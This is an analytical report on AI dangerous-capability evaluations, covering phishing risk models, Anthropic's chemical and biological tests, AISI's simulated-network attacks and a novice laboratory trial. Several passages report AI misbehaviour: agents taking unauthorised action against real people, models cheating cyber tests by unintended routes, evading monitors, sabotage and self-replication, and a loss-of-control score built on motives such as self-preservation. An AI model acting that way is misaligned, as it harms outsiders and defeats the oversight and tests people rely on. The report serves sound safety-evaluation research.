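In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) consider human attackers. They start with the broad concern that AI could change these attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond. They divide this concern into six areas: reconnaissance, social engineering (manipulating people), finding vulnerabilities, developing exploits, stealing credentials, and improving code and processes. Within social engineering, they choose phishing (messages that trick people into giving up information or access).

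They then look for variables that someone could measure, and for evidence about each one.

| Variable | Possible sources of evidence | A finding they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic content | Benchmarks; attempts to get past refusals | Popular models convincingly imitated well-known brands without a jailbreak |
| Targeting | Benchmarks; reports on real attackers | 54% of people clicked in an automated, personalised campaign, as with human experts, against 12% for ordinary phishing |
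| Automation | Tests of planning and tool use; prices of criminal AI services | An older model took 29 seconds on average to build a basic phishing page, but succeeded in only 31% of attempts |
| Volume | Historical counts; studies of uplift | Observed attacks rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025 |
| Defence | Tests of filters; response times; studies of staff training | One model detected 97% of phishing emails with no false alarms |

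Not all of this evidence is about AI. The rise in volume, for instance, covers more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI cannot explain all of it.

Jackson and colleagues propose combining the variables in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a set of possible states with probabilities, and arrows show which variables affect others. They prefer it to a fault tree because it is easier to update as evidence arrives. Their illustrative example ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email, and they do not calculate an overall probability for it.

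A smaller network shows how the calculation would work. Suppose that 10% of phishing emails are of expert quality without AI and 80% are with it. Filters miss 20% of expert-quality emails and 5% of crude ones. Of the people who receive them, 54% click on the expert-quality emails and 12% on the crude ones. Only the click rates come from the table. The chance that an email gets through and someone clicks is then

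without AI: (0.1 × 0.20 × 0.54) + (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.12) = 1.6%

with AI: (0.8 × 0.20 × 0.54) + (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.12) = 8.8%

If defenders then install a filter that misses only 3% of either type, the chance falls to about 1.4%, slightly lower than before attackers had AI. A test of how well a model writes emails would not detect this drop.

The network also accounts for better emails being more likely both to get past the filter and to fool the reader. For the case without AI, multiplying the average miss rate by the average click rate would give 1.1% instead of 1.6%.

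Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning test results into the probabilities that such a network needs. The final event is also much narrower than the original concern, because one click is not yet a successful attack and phishing is only part of one of the six areas. The case is more useful for showing which variables a developer can measure by testing its model (the first three) and which depend mainly on outside data.

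### Which steps do Anthropic's tests cover?

Anthropic's February 2026 report groups its tests for chemical and biological weapons by type of evidence. Sorting them by the step each test represents in the pathway to harm makes gaps in coverage easier to see.

| Step | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire the weapon | Two-day planning trial | None |
| Designing the agent | Not needed | Creative biology questions (0.60; people with PhDs scored 0.14); six computational tasks (all above the lower threshold, three above the upper one); expert trial and red-teaming |
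| Working out laboratory procedures | Two long virology tasks (0.89 and 0.91; threshold 0.8); image-based virology questions (0.48; experts scored 0.22); four tests of laboratory knowledge (all above the human baseline) | Trial in which PhD-level experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus (5.6 critical failures on average; 1.8 or more counted towards a rule-out) |
| Doing the laboratory work | None | None |
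| Deploying the weapon | None | None |

None of the listed tests is specific to chemical weapons either. The scores also come from several models, so the table does not describe what any single model can do. For example, the planning trial scores come from Claude Opus 4, and one of the virology scores comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some of the gaps are easier to defend than others. Anthropic gives priority to biological agents that could cause a pandemic, and Righetti considered running the operation the easiest of his three barriers to such an attack. This is a reason to test deployment later, but not to assume that AI could not help with it. The argument is weaker for chemical weapons, because Anthropic expects a chemical catastrophe to require many separate attacks. The lack of hands-on laboratory work matters more, because even a model that does well on every written test may give advice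 that a novice could not follow.

For novel weapons, Anthropic says it has not yet developed detailed threat models of which kinds of AI help would matter most. It therefore had to choose tests without a full tree, and it describes the results as general indications of risk. It calls the creative biology questions a weak signal with no clear threshold, even though the model scored more than four times as high as people with PhDs. The automated test results mostly look worrying, while the exercises with experts showed critical errors and few original ideas. Anthropic seems to have relied mainly on the expert exercises when it judged that the model could not yet provide serious help.

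In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) argued that asking whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" is ambiguous and leaves too much out. They argued that planning is only one step, and that the question does not fit specialised biological models, which design molecules rather than write plans. They started from a 2018 National Academies list of technical barriers and matched each barrier with AI abilities that might lower it.

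### How large should each task be?

Small tasks are easy to repeat, and a failure shows which ability is missing. But they don't test whether a model can connect the steps. In one of the AI Security Institute's tests, models had to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could retrieve the component sequences but struggled to put them together in the right order. Testing retrieval alone would have made them look more capable than they were.

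Large tasks include those links, but failures are harder to interpret. A model that succeeds at each step of a ten-step task 80% of the time will complete the whole task in about 11% of attempts. It has roughly a one-in-three chance of failing ten attempts in a row. An evaluator who looked only at the final result might conclude that the model lacked some essential ability, although it was fairly good at every step.

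One compromise is to run the same task with different amounts of help. In the easier version of the plasmid task, the institute told models which database entries to retrieve. In the harder version, the models had to work out what they needed. A model that passes only the easier version can search the database but probably cannot identify the right components.

Even a rough division can reveal more than a single score. *FUSE* measured 12 commercial models at three stages of a chemical or biological misuse path: their knowledge, their resistance to repeated attempts to make them answer, and the usability of their answers once they complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and the most resistant models gave answers that were no less usable once they complied. The framework reports each stage separately, partly because the scores are in different units and can't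 be meaningfully added.

Small tests of required steps are therefore useful for ruling out a dangerous capability. Once a model passes most of them, more small tests add little information, and a longer test is worth the expense.

### Testing the model alone or with a person

If the AI system is the threat actor, evaluators test it alone. For misuse, whether the test includes people depends on who would carry out the step. If a model can complete a computer-based step by itself, a novice could hand the step over to it, so a trial with people may be unnecessary. If the model fails, misuse is still possible because a person might supply what the model lacked. Physical steps need a person in the test unless the model can control laboratory equipment. Phishing tests need people as recipients because a program cannot easily judge whether an email would fool someone.

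The participants should resemble the assumed attacker. Anthropic used PhD-level experts in its trials for novel weapons, where the threat actor might have expert backing. The AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write protocols for a virology procedure. Those with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

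This does not mean that they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the same odds ratio would imply a success rate of 54% with AI, or 2.7 times as high. The institute also tested some AI-written protocols in a laboratory to check that its scoring identified workable ones. This supports the scoring but does not show that the non-experts could have carried out the procedure themselves.

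Trials with people are expensive, so whether to run one also depends on whether the result could change a decision. For known weapons, Anthropic gives its stronger safeguards to any model about as capable as Claude Opus 4 or better, and it uses automated tests to compare them. It reserves uplift trials for less capable models, where the result could change which safeguards they get. This is a sensible way to choose between two existing levels of protection, but it means Anthropic did not measure how much Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, would help people plan to acquire a known weapon. It did run the two expert trials on novel weapons with that model.

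## Which abilities matter in many threat models at once?

Designers who draw a separate tree for each harm find the same enabling capabilities on several trees. An AI system has to work for a long time without help to replicate itself, sabotage its developer's research, or break into a company's network, so a test of that ability gives evidence about all three threats.

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities in 2023, five of which matter in many threat models: long-range planning, deception, persuasion, AI development and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is in training, under test or in real use). They left out skills such as browsing the internet and understanding text. Many threat models also require those skills, but every leading AI model has them, so testing for them would not help distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

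Google tested its first Gemini models for several of these abilities. *Gemini* (2023) reports that they struggled with hacking challenges that required longer exploration and planning. Models have since improved greatly. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI whose weights anyone can download, on a simulated company network that an expert would need about 20 hours to attack. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models did so in six or seven. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 kept track of an attack and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2, an earlier open model. Those skills would be just as useful in a long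 fraud or research project.

For each ability, the table lists two threat models that require it and one way to test it. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models for many of the same abilities.

| Ability | Threat models that need it | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Long autonomous work and planning | Cyberattacks run by AI; sabotage inside an AI developer | Attack a simulated company network in 32 steps (UK AISI and CAISI) |
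| Tool use | Cyberattacks; design of novel biological weapons | Realistic tasks on a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench 4.0) |
| Acquiring resources | Self-replication; a terrorist group's purchase of materials | Open an account with a simulated computing provider (RepliBench) |
| Persuading people | Phishing; an AI system that talks an employee into giving it access | One-to-one conversations with human participants (*Gemini*) |
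| Situational awareness | Sabotage; self-replication | See whether a model with an incentive to do so can work out and change its surrounding infrastructure (*Gemini*) |
| Acting unnoticed | Sabotage; state espionage | Have another AI model check the record of a finished task for misbehaviour (Huang and colleagues) |
| AI research | Runaway progress from automated research; an attacker who improves a public model | Improve machine-learning code and train small models (Anthropic) |

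A human attacker may already have some of these abilities, or can pay other people for them. A model's failure to persuade anyone therefore does little to rule out misuse by a skilled fraudster, though it is better evidence against an AI system that would have to win over an employee by itself. (Persuasion can also do gradual harm across a whole population, with no attack at all.)

Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities. Huang and colleagues built a score for one such combination, in which an AI system escapes human control:

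loss-of-control score = M × C × E

The score is the product of three factors, M, C and E, so one very weak factor keeps it low. M measures misaligned motives, such as self-preservation. C measures the capability to cause harm, including autonomy and hacking. E measures the ability to evade monitoring, including situational awareness, deception and persuasion.

The researchers compared these scores with the models' behaviour in 400 simulated cases. They counted a failure only if a model completed the harmful task and the monitor, an older model (GPT-4.1), missed it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between score and average failure rate was 0.84. For individual scenarios it was 0.57, so the score is better at ranking models than at predicting where each will fail. Some agreement is expected because the researchers built each scenario from the same abilities that the score measures.

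### Why AI research has its own threat model

Most enabling capabilities make a particular attack easier, but the ability to do AI research could also make the next model better at everything else on the list. Anthropic treats automated research as a separate threat partly for this reason. It says extreme acceleration "puts a very broad set of risks on the table", including some that its report doesn't discuss. It also worries that a country with a self-reinforcing lead in AI could gain a large military advantage, and that AI systems with dangerous goals could use the new technology. The company thinks the stakes could be several times those of its other threat models, but its staff disagree about how likely the harm is.

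Suppose that, at today's pace, models would give serious help with one kind of attack in 12 months, another in 24 and a third in 36. If AI doubles the pace of AI progress, those times fall to 6, 12 and 18 months. Hospitals, regulators and software owners would have half as long to prepare for each attack. Assessors would also have less time, because Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months and each report would have to cover twice as much progress.

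According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's policy, a fourfold rise in individual researchers' productivity would less than double the field's pace of progress because of diminishing returns. Acceleration also matters less for threats with physical bottlenecks, such as access to controlled materials. A model's ability to speed up research is nonetheless hard to track. Anthropic's models have nearly saturated some of its research tests. METR (2026) objected that the company's February argument overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was seeing signs of acceleration by August.

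### When several threats rise together

Shared abilities also change how assessors should combine risks. If three threats are independent and each has a 10% chance of becoming practical this year, the chance that all three do is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that all three depend heavily on reliable long-range planning, which has a 10% chance of arriving this year. If it arrives, each threat has an 82% chance of becoming practical. If it doesn't, each has a 2% chance. Every threat still has a 10% chance overall, but

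P(all three) = (0.1 × 0.82³) + (0.9 × 0.02³) = 5.5%

This is about 55 times the independent estimate. The chance of at least one threat becoming practical falls from 27% to 15%, because the threats now tend to arrive together or not at all. The average number of new threats per year stays at 0.3. An assessor who assumes independence can get the average right but badly underestimate how likely the worst years are, when the same officials and safety teams would have to deal with several threats at once.

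Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a partial remedy. Their method traces pathways forward from a system's capabilities as well as backward from harms, which makes it easier to notice that several harms share a cause. They suggest estimating likelihood in broad bands, such as powers of ten, though a 55-fold error would still put the estimate in the wrong band.

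A single testing mistake can also affect several threat models. Anthropic's February case against sabotage relied partly on Claude Opus 4.6's limited ability in long software tasks. The model's low rating for automated research also depended on limited capability, and staff named its inability to manage ambiguous, week-long work as a key gap. If testers had failed to draw out the model's full ability on long tasks, both arguments would have been weaker, so together they give less reassurance than two arguments that depend on separate abilities.

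### Could one general score replace the separate tests?

If many abilities rise together, a developer could save a lot of money by measuring only the overall rise. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic has an internal version, which appears in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview.

There is good evidence for a general factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance between models. The first component captured about half the variance, and its weights were all positive. The second was borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category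 and 0.68 between those in different categories, so a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at programming too.

The general score also predicts long autonomous work. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, general capability explained about 75% of the variation in time horizons on held-out data. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) reports a fit of 98% for 14 recent reasoning models. Hacking ability may follow the same pattern. The AI Security Institute thinks it increasingly emerges as a by-product of progress in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

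Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises correlations. Time horizons have also grown year by year, so they would correlate with a general score even if the two were only loosely related. Developers more often need to compare a new model with its recent rivals, and these correlations are less informative for that comparison.

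Epoch AI's benchmarks are also a poor sample of dangerous abilities. Those weighted most heavily in the first component cover subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, and none of them tests persuasion, concealment or weapons. Researchers also disagree about whether there is only one factor. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors with another that found one. Modelling assumptions determine the size of the scale's intervals, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out, so a ten-point rise has no fixed meaning in terms of harm.

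Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Past benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in the second component, which it calls "Claudiness." Several Claude models were better at using computers, and worse at advanced mathematics, than their general level would suggest, which matches Anthropic's apparent priorities.

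If a developer stops training a model in one dangerous skill, that skill should improve anyway in a deep world but fall behind in a contingent world.

### What happened when Moonshot removed hacking data

Kimi K3 fits the general factor poorly. It did well on general benchmarks, but in 41 tasks tested by UK AISI and CAISI, it never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The leading models did so in 20 of the 41 on average. A US official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. The Decoder suggests that, if this is true, those outputs would have contained little advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters block such requests.

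For the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data on purpose. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, with the hacking material removed | 81% |
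| K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. The released version still scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A developer can apparently lower one ability while keeping a model competitive in a closely related one, which is hard to explain if a single ability determines performance on every task.

But the cuts removed only 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points the model would otherwise have gained over K3. The remaining 47.7 points must have come from other training, such as ordinary programming, or from hacking material Moonshot missed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes training across hundreds of domains, with gains in all of them. Such broad gains fit either explanation, but they make it hard to hold back one skill by removing only the data that is obviously about it.

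A general score therefore seems good enough for deciding when to test a model, but not for determining what it can do. If the score jumps, several threats may have grown at once, and the developer should rerun the tests for all of them. The score also doesn't measure what a model tends to do. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often in their simulations, mainly because the two differed in how well they evaded the monitor.

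The harm from relying on the general score depends on whether it overstates or understates the danger. It would have overstated K3's hacking ability, and the developer would have taken some unnecessary precautions. But a model with a modest general score and intensive training in one dangerous field would look safer than it was, and only a test in that field would reveal the danger. If the weights are open, anyone with the data and computing power can add that training after the developer has finished testing.

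## If a model passes the separate tests, can it carry out the whole attack?

A model can have every skill an attack requires and still fail at the attack. If an attack has ten steps and the model succeeds at each one 90% of the time, multiplying the success rates gives 0.9¹⁰, or about a 35% chance of completing all ten. But this assumes that the attacker gets only one try at each step and that the steps succeed or fail independently, and both assumptions can be false in a real attack.

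### Retries and shared causes

An attacker who can try each step up to three times fails at a step only if all three tries fail. The chance of getting past each step rises to 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%, and the chance of completing all ten rises to 99%.

The steps may also share a cause of success or failure. Suppose every step succeeds if the attacker has found a reliable way around the model's refusals and fails otherwise, and the attacker finds one 90% of the time. Each step still has a 90% success rate when tested alone, but the whole attack also succeeds 90% of the time. Retrying doesn't help in the other 10% of cases, because the same obstacle blocks every attempt.

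Retries also help much less if materials run out, if errors go unnoticed, or if each try risks detection. The table shows how much these conditions matter for the same ten steps.

| Conditions | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| One try per step | 35% |
| Enough materials for one spare try in total | 70% |
| Three tries at the whole sequence, starting again after any failure | 72% |
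| Three tries per step, but half of all failures go unnoticed and ruin the attack | 58% |
| Three tries per step, but each try carries a 5% risk of discovery, which ends the attack | 56% |
| Three tries per step, with none of these problems | 99% |
| One shared cause decides every step | 90% |

The same test scores are therefore consistent with a chance of success anywhere from 35% to 99%. To narrow that range, an assessor has to know how much a failed try would set the attacker back, whether the attacker would notice the failure, and what the steps have in common.

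### What separate tests leave out

The designer of a single-step test does part of the attacker's work by choosing the step and supplying correct inputs. In a real attack, the model or the person using it has to choose each step, use the results of earlier ones, and notice when any of those results are wrong. If several people are involved, someone also has to coordinate them.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model solved 20 of 22 separate hacking challenges at least once, but its average success rate on full attack workflows was 59%. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since solving a challenge once is easier than solving it reliably. The workflows also required planning and recovery from failures.

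Separate tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. A model that cannot analyse a protected program might find the password it needs elsewhere on the network. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability. When a model reaches the goal by a route the designer did not intend, its score is a poor measure of the intended skill, but a real attacker would be satisfied.

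### End-to-end tests on simulated networks

AISI avoids some of these problems by giving a model a whole simulated network to attack. The attack on one of its networks, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that these steps form nine milestones, ending with the theft of data from a protected database. The model has to work out the steps itself, and its score records how far it gets. Kimi K3 later completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

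In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole network. AISI reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven unsuccessful attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also completed a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

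Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly increase the chance of completing a sequence this long. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% success rate per step to have a 30% chance of completing them all, and a 98.4% success rate to have a 60% chance. A component test with 50 questions could easily miss the difference between those two success rates, even though the higher one doubles the chance of a complete attack.

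The Last Ones was small and weakly defended, and its designers had deliberately left a way through. For its next test, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The simulated network followed many standard security practices, and its designers planted no route through it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that Britain's NCSC reviewed the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether models can find and exploit a route by themselves.

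AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced in December that both models had succeeded in every completed run.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (an unrelated fault stopped a twelfth) | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%. Even so, the result directly shows that the models can connect the steps of an attack, which no set of component scores could show. The models also formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not previously seen on its networks.

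The result matters for OpenAI's safety policy. Under that policy, a model reaches the highest cyber threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal, or if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems. AISI considers its results evidence for OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both Astra models.

The test conditions limit how far the results apply to real networks. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a configuration error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they started out like an attacker who already has a foothold. The test therefore provides little evidence about their ability to break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two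 starting points separately in the next version.

Zero Energy also had automated security controls but no security team to detect and respond to attacks. A failed attempt used up some time and money, but no one shut the models out afterward. If a security team had a 2% chance of catching the attacker each hour, GPT-6.2 Astra would have about a 73% chance of staying undetected for its median run. GPT-6 Astra, which took much longer, would have only a 42% chance. Both models had perfect scores without defenders, so their speed may be more informative than their scores.

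The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer possible ways in. Thesis9 reports that AISI regards the result as a floor on the models' abilities. That is reasonable for similar environments, but the result does not establish a minimum success rate against a company with active defenders. Irregular's tests on real software and hardware also give some reason for caution, because GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest category.

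### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The evidence from biology is much less clear. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions.

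The participants worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had five harmless tasks that together represent the stages of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and left them to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

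The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The table's percentages for individual tasks are calculated from the ratios and differences Hong and colleagues published.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
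| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. But the interval for the core tasks is wide, and AI access could have had any effect from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

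The trial is more informative about very large effects. The interval for the core tasks runs from a fall of 9.9 percentage points to a rise of 6.9. Righetti, also a senior author of the trial, had based his high-risk scenario on a model that lets an extra 10 in every 100 graduates build a virus within three months. The models of mid-2025 probably did not help these participants that much. However, graduates working full time for three months might have gained more than the trial's undergraduates, who worked half days for eight weeks.

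There are also signs of a modest benefit. The AI group grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after the results were in, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Progress through early stages could help an attacker who has more time, but the same obstacle could also stop that attacker a few weeks later.

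DNA assembly shows why unnoticed errors set novices back so much. The models often gave participants wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no quicker to request the correct ones. An expert might have recognised the bad advice, but a novice often has to wait for the experiment to fail, and may not know which instruction caused the failure.

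The results also allow a rough check of whether the tasks were independent. Nobody could attempt virus production before succeeding at growing cells, so anyone who produced a virus and assembled the DNA had completed all three core tasks. If success at those two tasks had been independent, about four people across the two groups would have managed both, but nine did. People who succeeded at one difficult task therefore seem more likely to have succeeded at the other, though the numbers are small. Ability or persistence could explain this, since 25 participants left early or missed too many sessions. Multiplying the separate success rates would have underestimated how many people could complete all three tasks.

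Even those nine people did not complete an end-to-end test. For safety, the researchers kept the tasks unconnected, so participants did not produce the virus from the DNA they had assembled. They also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The trial measured whether one person could do several parts of the work, but did not test whether the result of each part was good enough to use in the next.

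The models are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, because the models and people's skill in using them are improving. The trial gives a baseline for later models, but it is weak evidence that a model released in late 2026 would give novices little help.

### Why the evidence differs between the two fields

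On a computer network, the model can do the work itself. It enters a command, gets the result almost immediately and tries something else if the command fails. Without active defenders, these conditions are close to those in which three tries per step raise the chance of success from 35% to 99%. In the laboratory, a person has to carry out the model's advice by hand. Participants could wait up to a day to learn whether their DNA was correct, and the model received only what they chose to describe or photograph. CSIS adds that AI training favours skills such as coding, where developers can easily check the answer.

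In some biological work, people with the right equipment can easily try again after a failure. CSIS describes a 2026 project in which researchers used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. A success rate of about 5% was good enough because the researchers could test many designs and recognise the successes. This is evidence that experts can combine AI design with laboratory work, which the novice trial did not test.

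The two fields also differ in what evaluators can safely test. AISI can build an entire company network and let a model attack it. This still carries some risk to outsiders, and AISI has disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Evaluators can reduce the risk by isolating the network, and Thesis9 reports that the models attacking Zero Energy had no internet access. But nobody can responsibly ask novices to rehearse an entire biological attack, so the novice trial could not have shown that its participants could connect the stages, however well they did. Not having that demonstration is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than repeated failure on a realistic network would be.

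Evaluators could close part of this gap by linking two or three harmless laboratory tasks, so that participants must use what they produced earlier. But if 6.6% of people succeed without AI, such a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to detect a doubling of that rate with 80% power, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Easier tasks or more time would reduce that number, but the trial would then represent a different attack or a different attacker.

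## Do the test tasks measure what really holds attackers back?

In 2025, novices with AI models answered written virology questions far better than novices with only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with models of about the same age found no significant gain in the work that novices completed. A high test score is a reason for concern only if the tested skill makes a difference to a real attack. The argument that it does has two premises:

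1. The test task needs the same skill as the real step.
2. That skill is scarce among the relevant threat actors, and its scarcity is what stops them.

If both premises hold, a model that gets better at the task removes a real limit on attackers. The argument also depends on the model being able to do the step itself or pass the skill on to a person.

Anthropic gives three reasons for being unsure how much its models would help a real attacker, and each weakens part of this argument. The company has "uncertainty about threat actor characteristics and skill levels", so it does not know which skills are scarce. It says that "experts disagree on the importance of tacit knowledge", the kind of skill that would be hardest to learn from a model. And it tests models on "proxies" for the dangerous tasks, but the proxies may require different skills.

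### Does the task need the same skill as the real step?

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is meant to measure tacit knowledge. Each question describes a problem in a virology laboratory, often with an image, and asks which of several statements about it are true. The questions were meant to have answers that nobody could find online. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22% on questions in their own specialties, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48%.

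A question counts as correct only if every statement in it is marked correctly, which makes the gap between the model and the experts look larger. On questions with five statements, someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time, independently, will get 22% of the questions right, while someone who is correct 86% of the time will get 47%. The model may therefore know more than the experts without knowing twice as much.

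In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers' biological tests. Of the three public benchmarks that developers used most, they considered the VCT much more informative than the other two, WMDP and LAB-Bench. WMDP mostly resembles a science quiz. In part of LAB-Bench, the model has to find artificial errors inserted into published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

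Even the VCT leaves out much of the work. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio researcher Cai acknowledges that the test asks only for single answers and supplies the necessary information. A novice in a laboratory would first have to notice that something was wrong and describe it accurately. Multiple-choice tests also can't measure manual skill. Ho and Berg think sceptics probably exaggerate the importance of manual skill, since some tacit knowledge is about judgement, which a written test can partly capture.

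Cyber tests can also measure the wrong skill. Many studies test whether a model can write convincing phishing emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails suspicious on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. A test of fluent writing would not show how much a model helps those scammers. Someone trying to break into one particular company does need convincing emails, so the right proxy task depends on the threat actor.

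When a test covers only part of what a step requires, a low score is more informative than a high one. Ho and Berg make this point about biology benchmarks, as does the blog Planned Obsolescence. David Krueger, a machine learning professor whom Zhang quotes, seems to hold the opposite view, that tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The first view fits tests of a skill that every attacker needs, where a failure is reassuring if the testers tried hard to get the model to pass. Krueger's view fits tests of a realistic attack. A model that completes one is alarming, but a model that fails might only have needed better tools or more attempts.

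### Is that skill what stops attackers?

A well-chosen task may still test an ability that attackers already have. Lukošiūtė and Swanda of Cisco note that the FBI's complaints centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group saw a steady rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing phishing emails was probably not what held attackers back.

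The inference is plausible but far from certain. Better emails could produce more victims without more attacks. The researchers also acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt AI, in which case attacks would rise gradually later.

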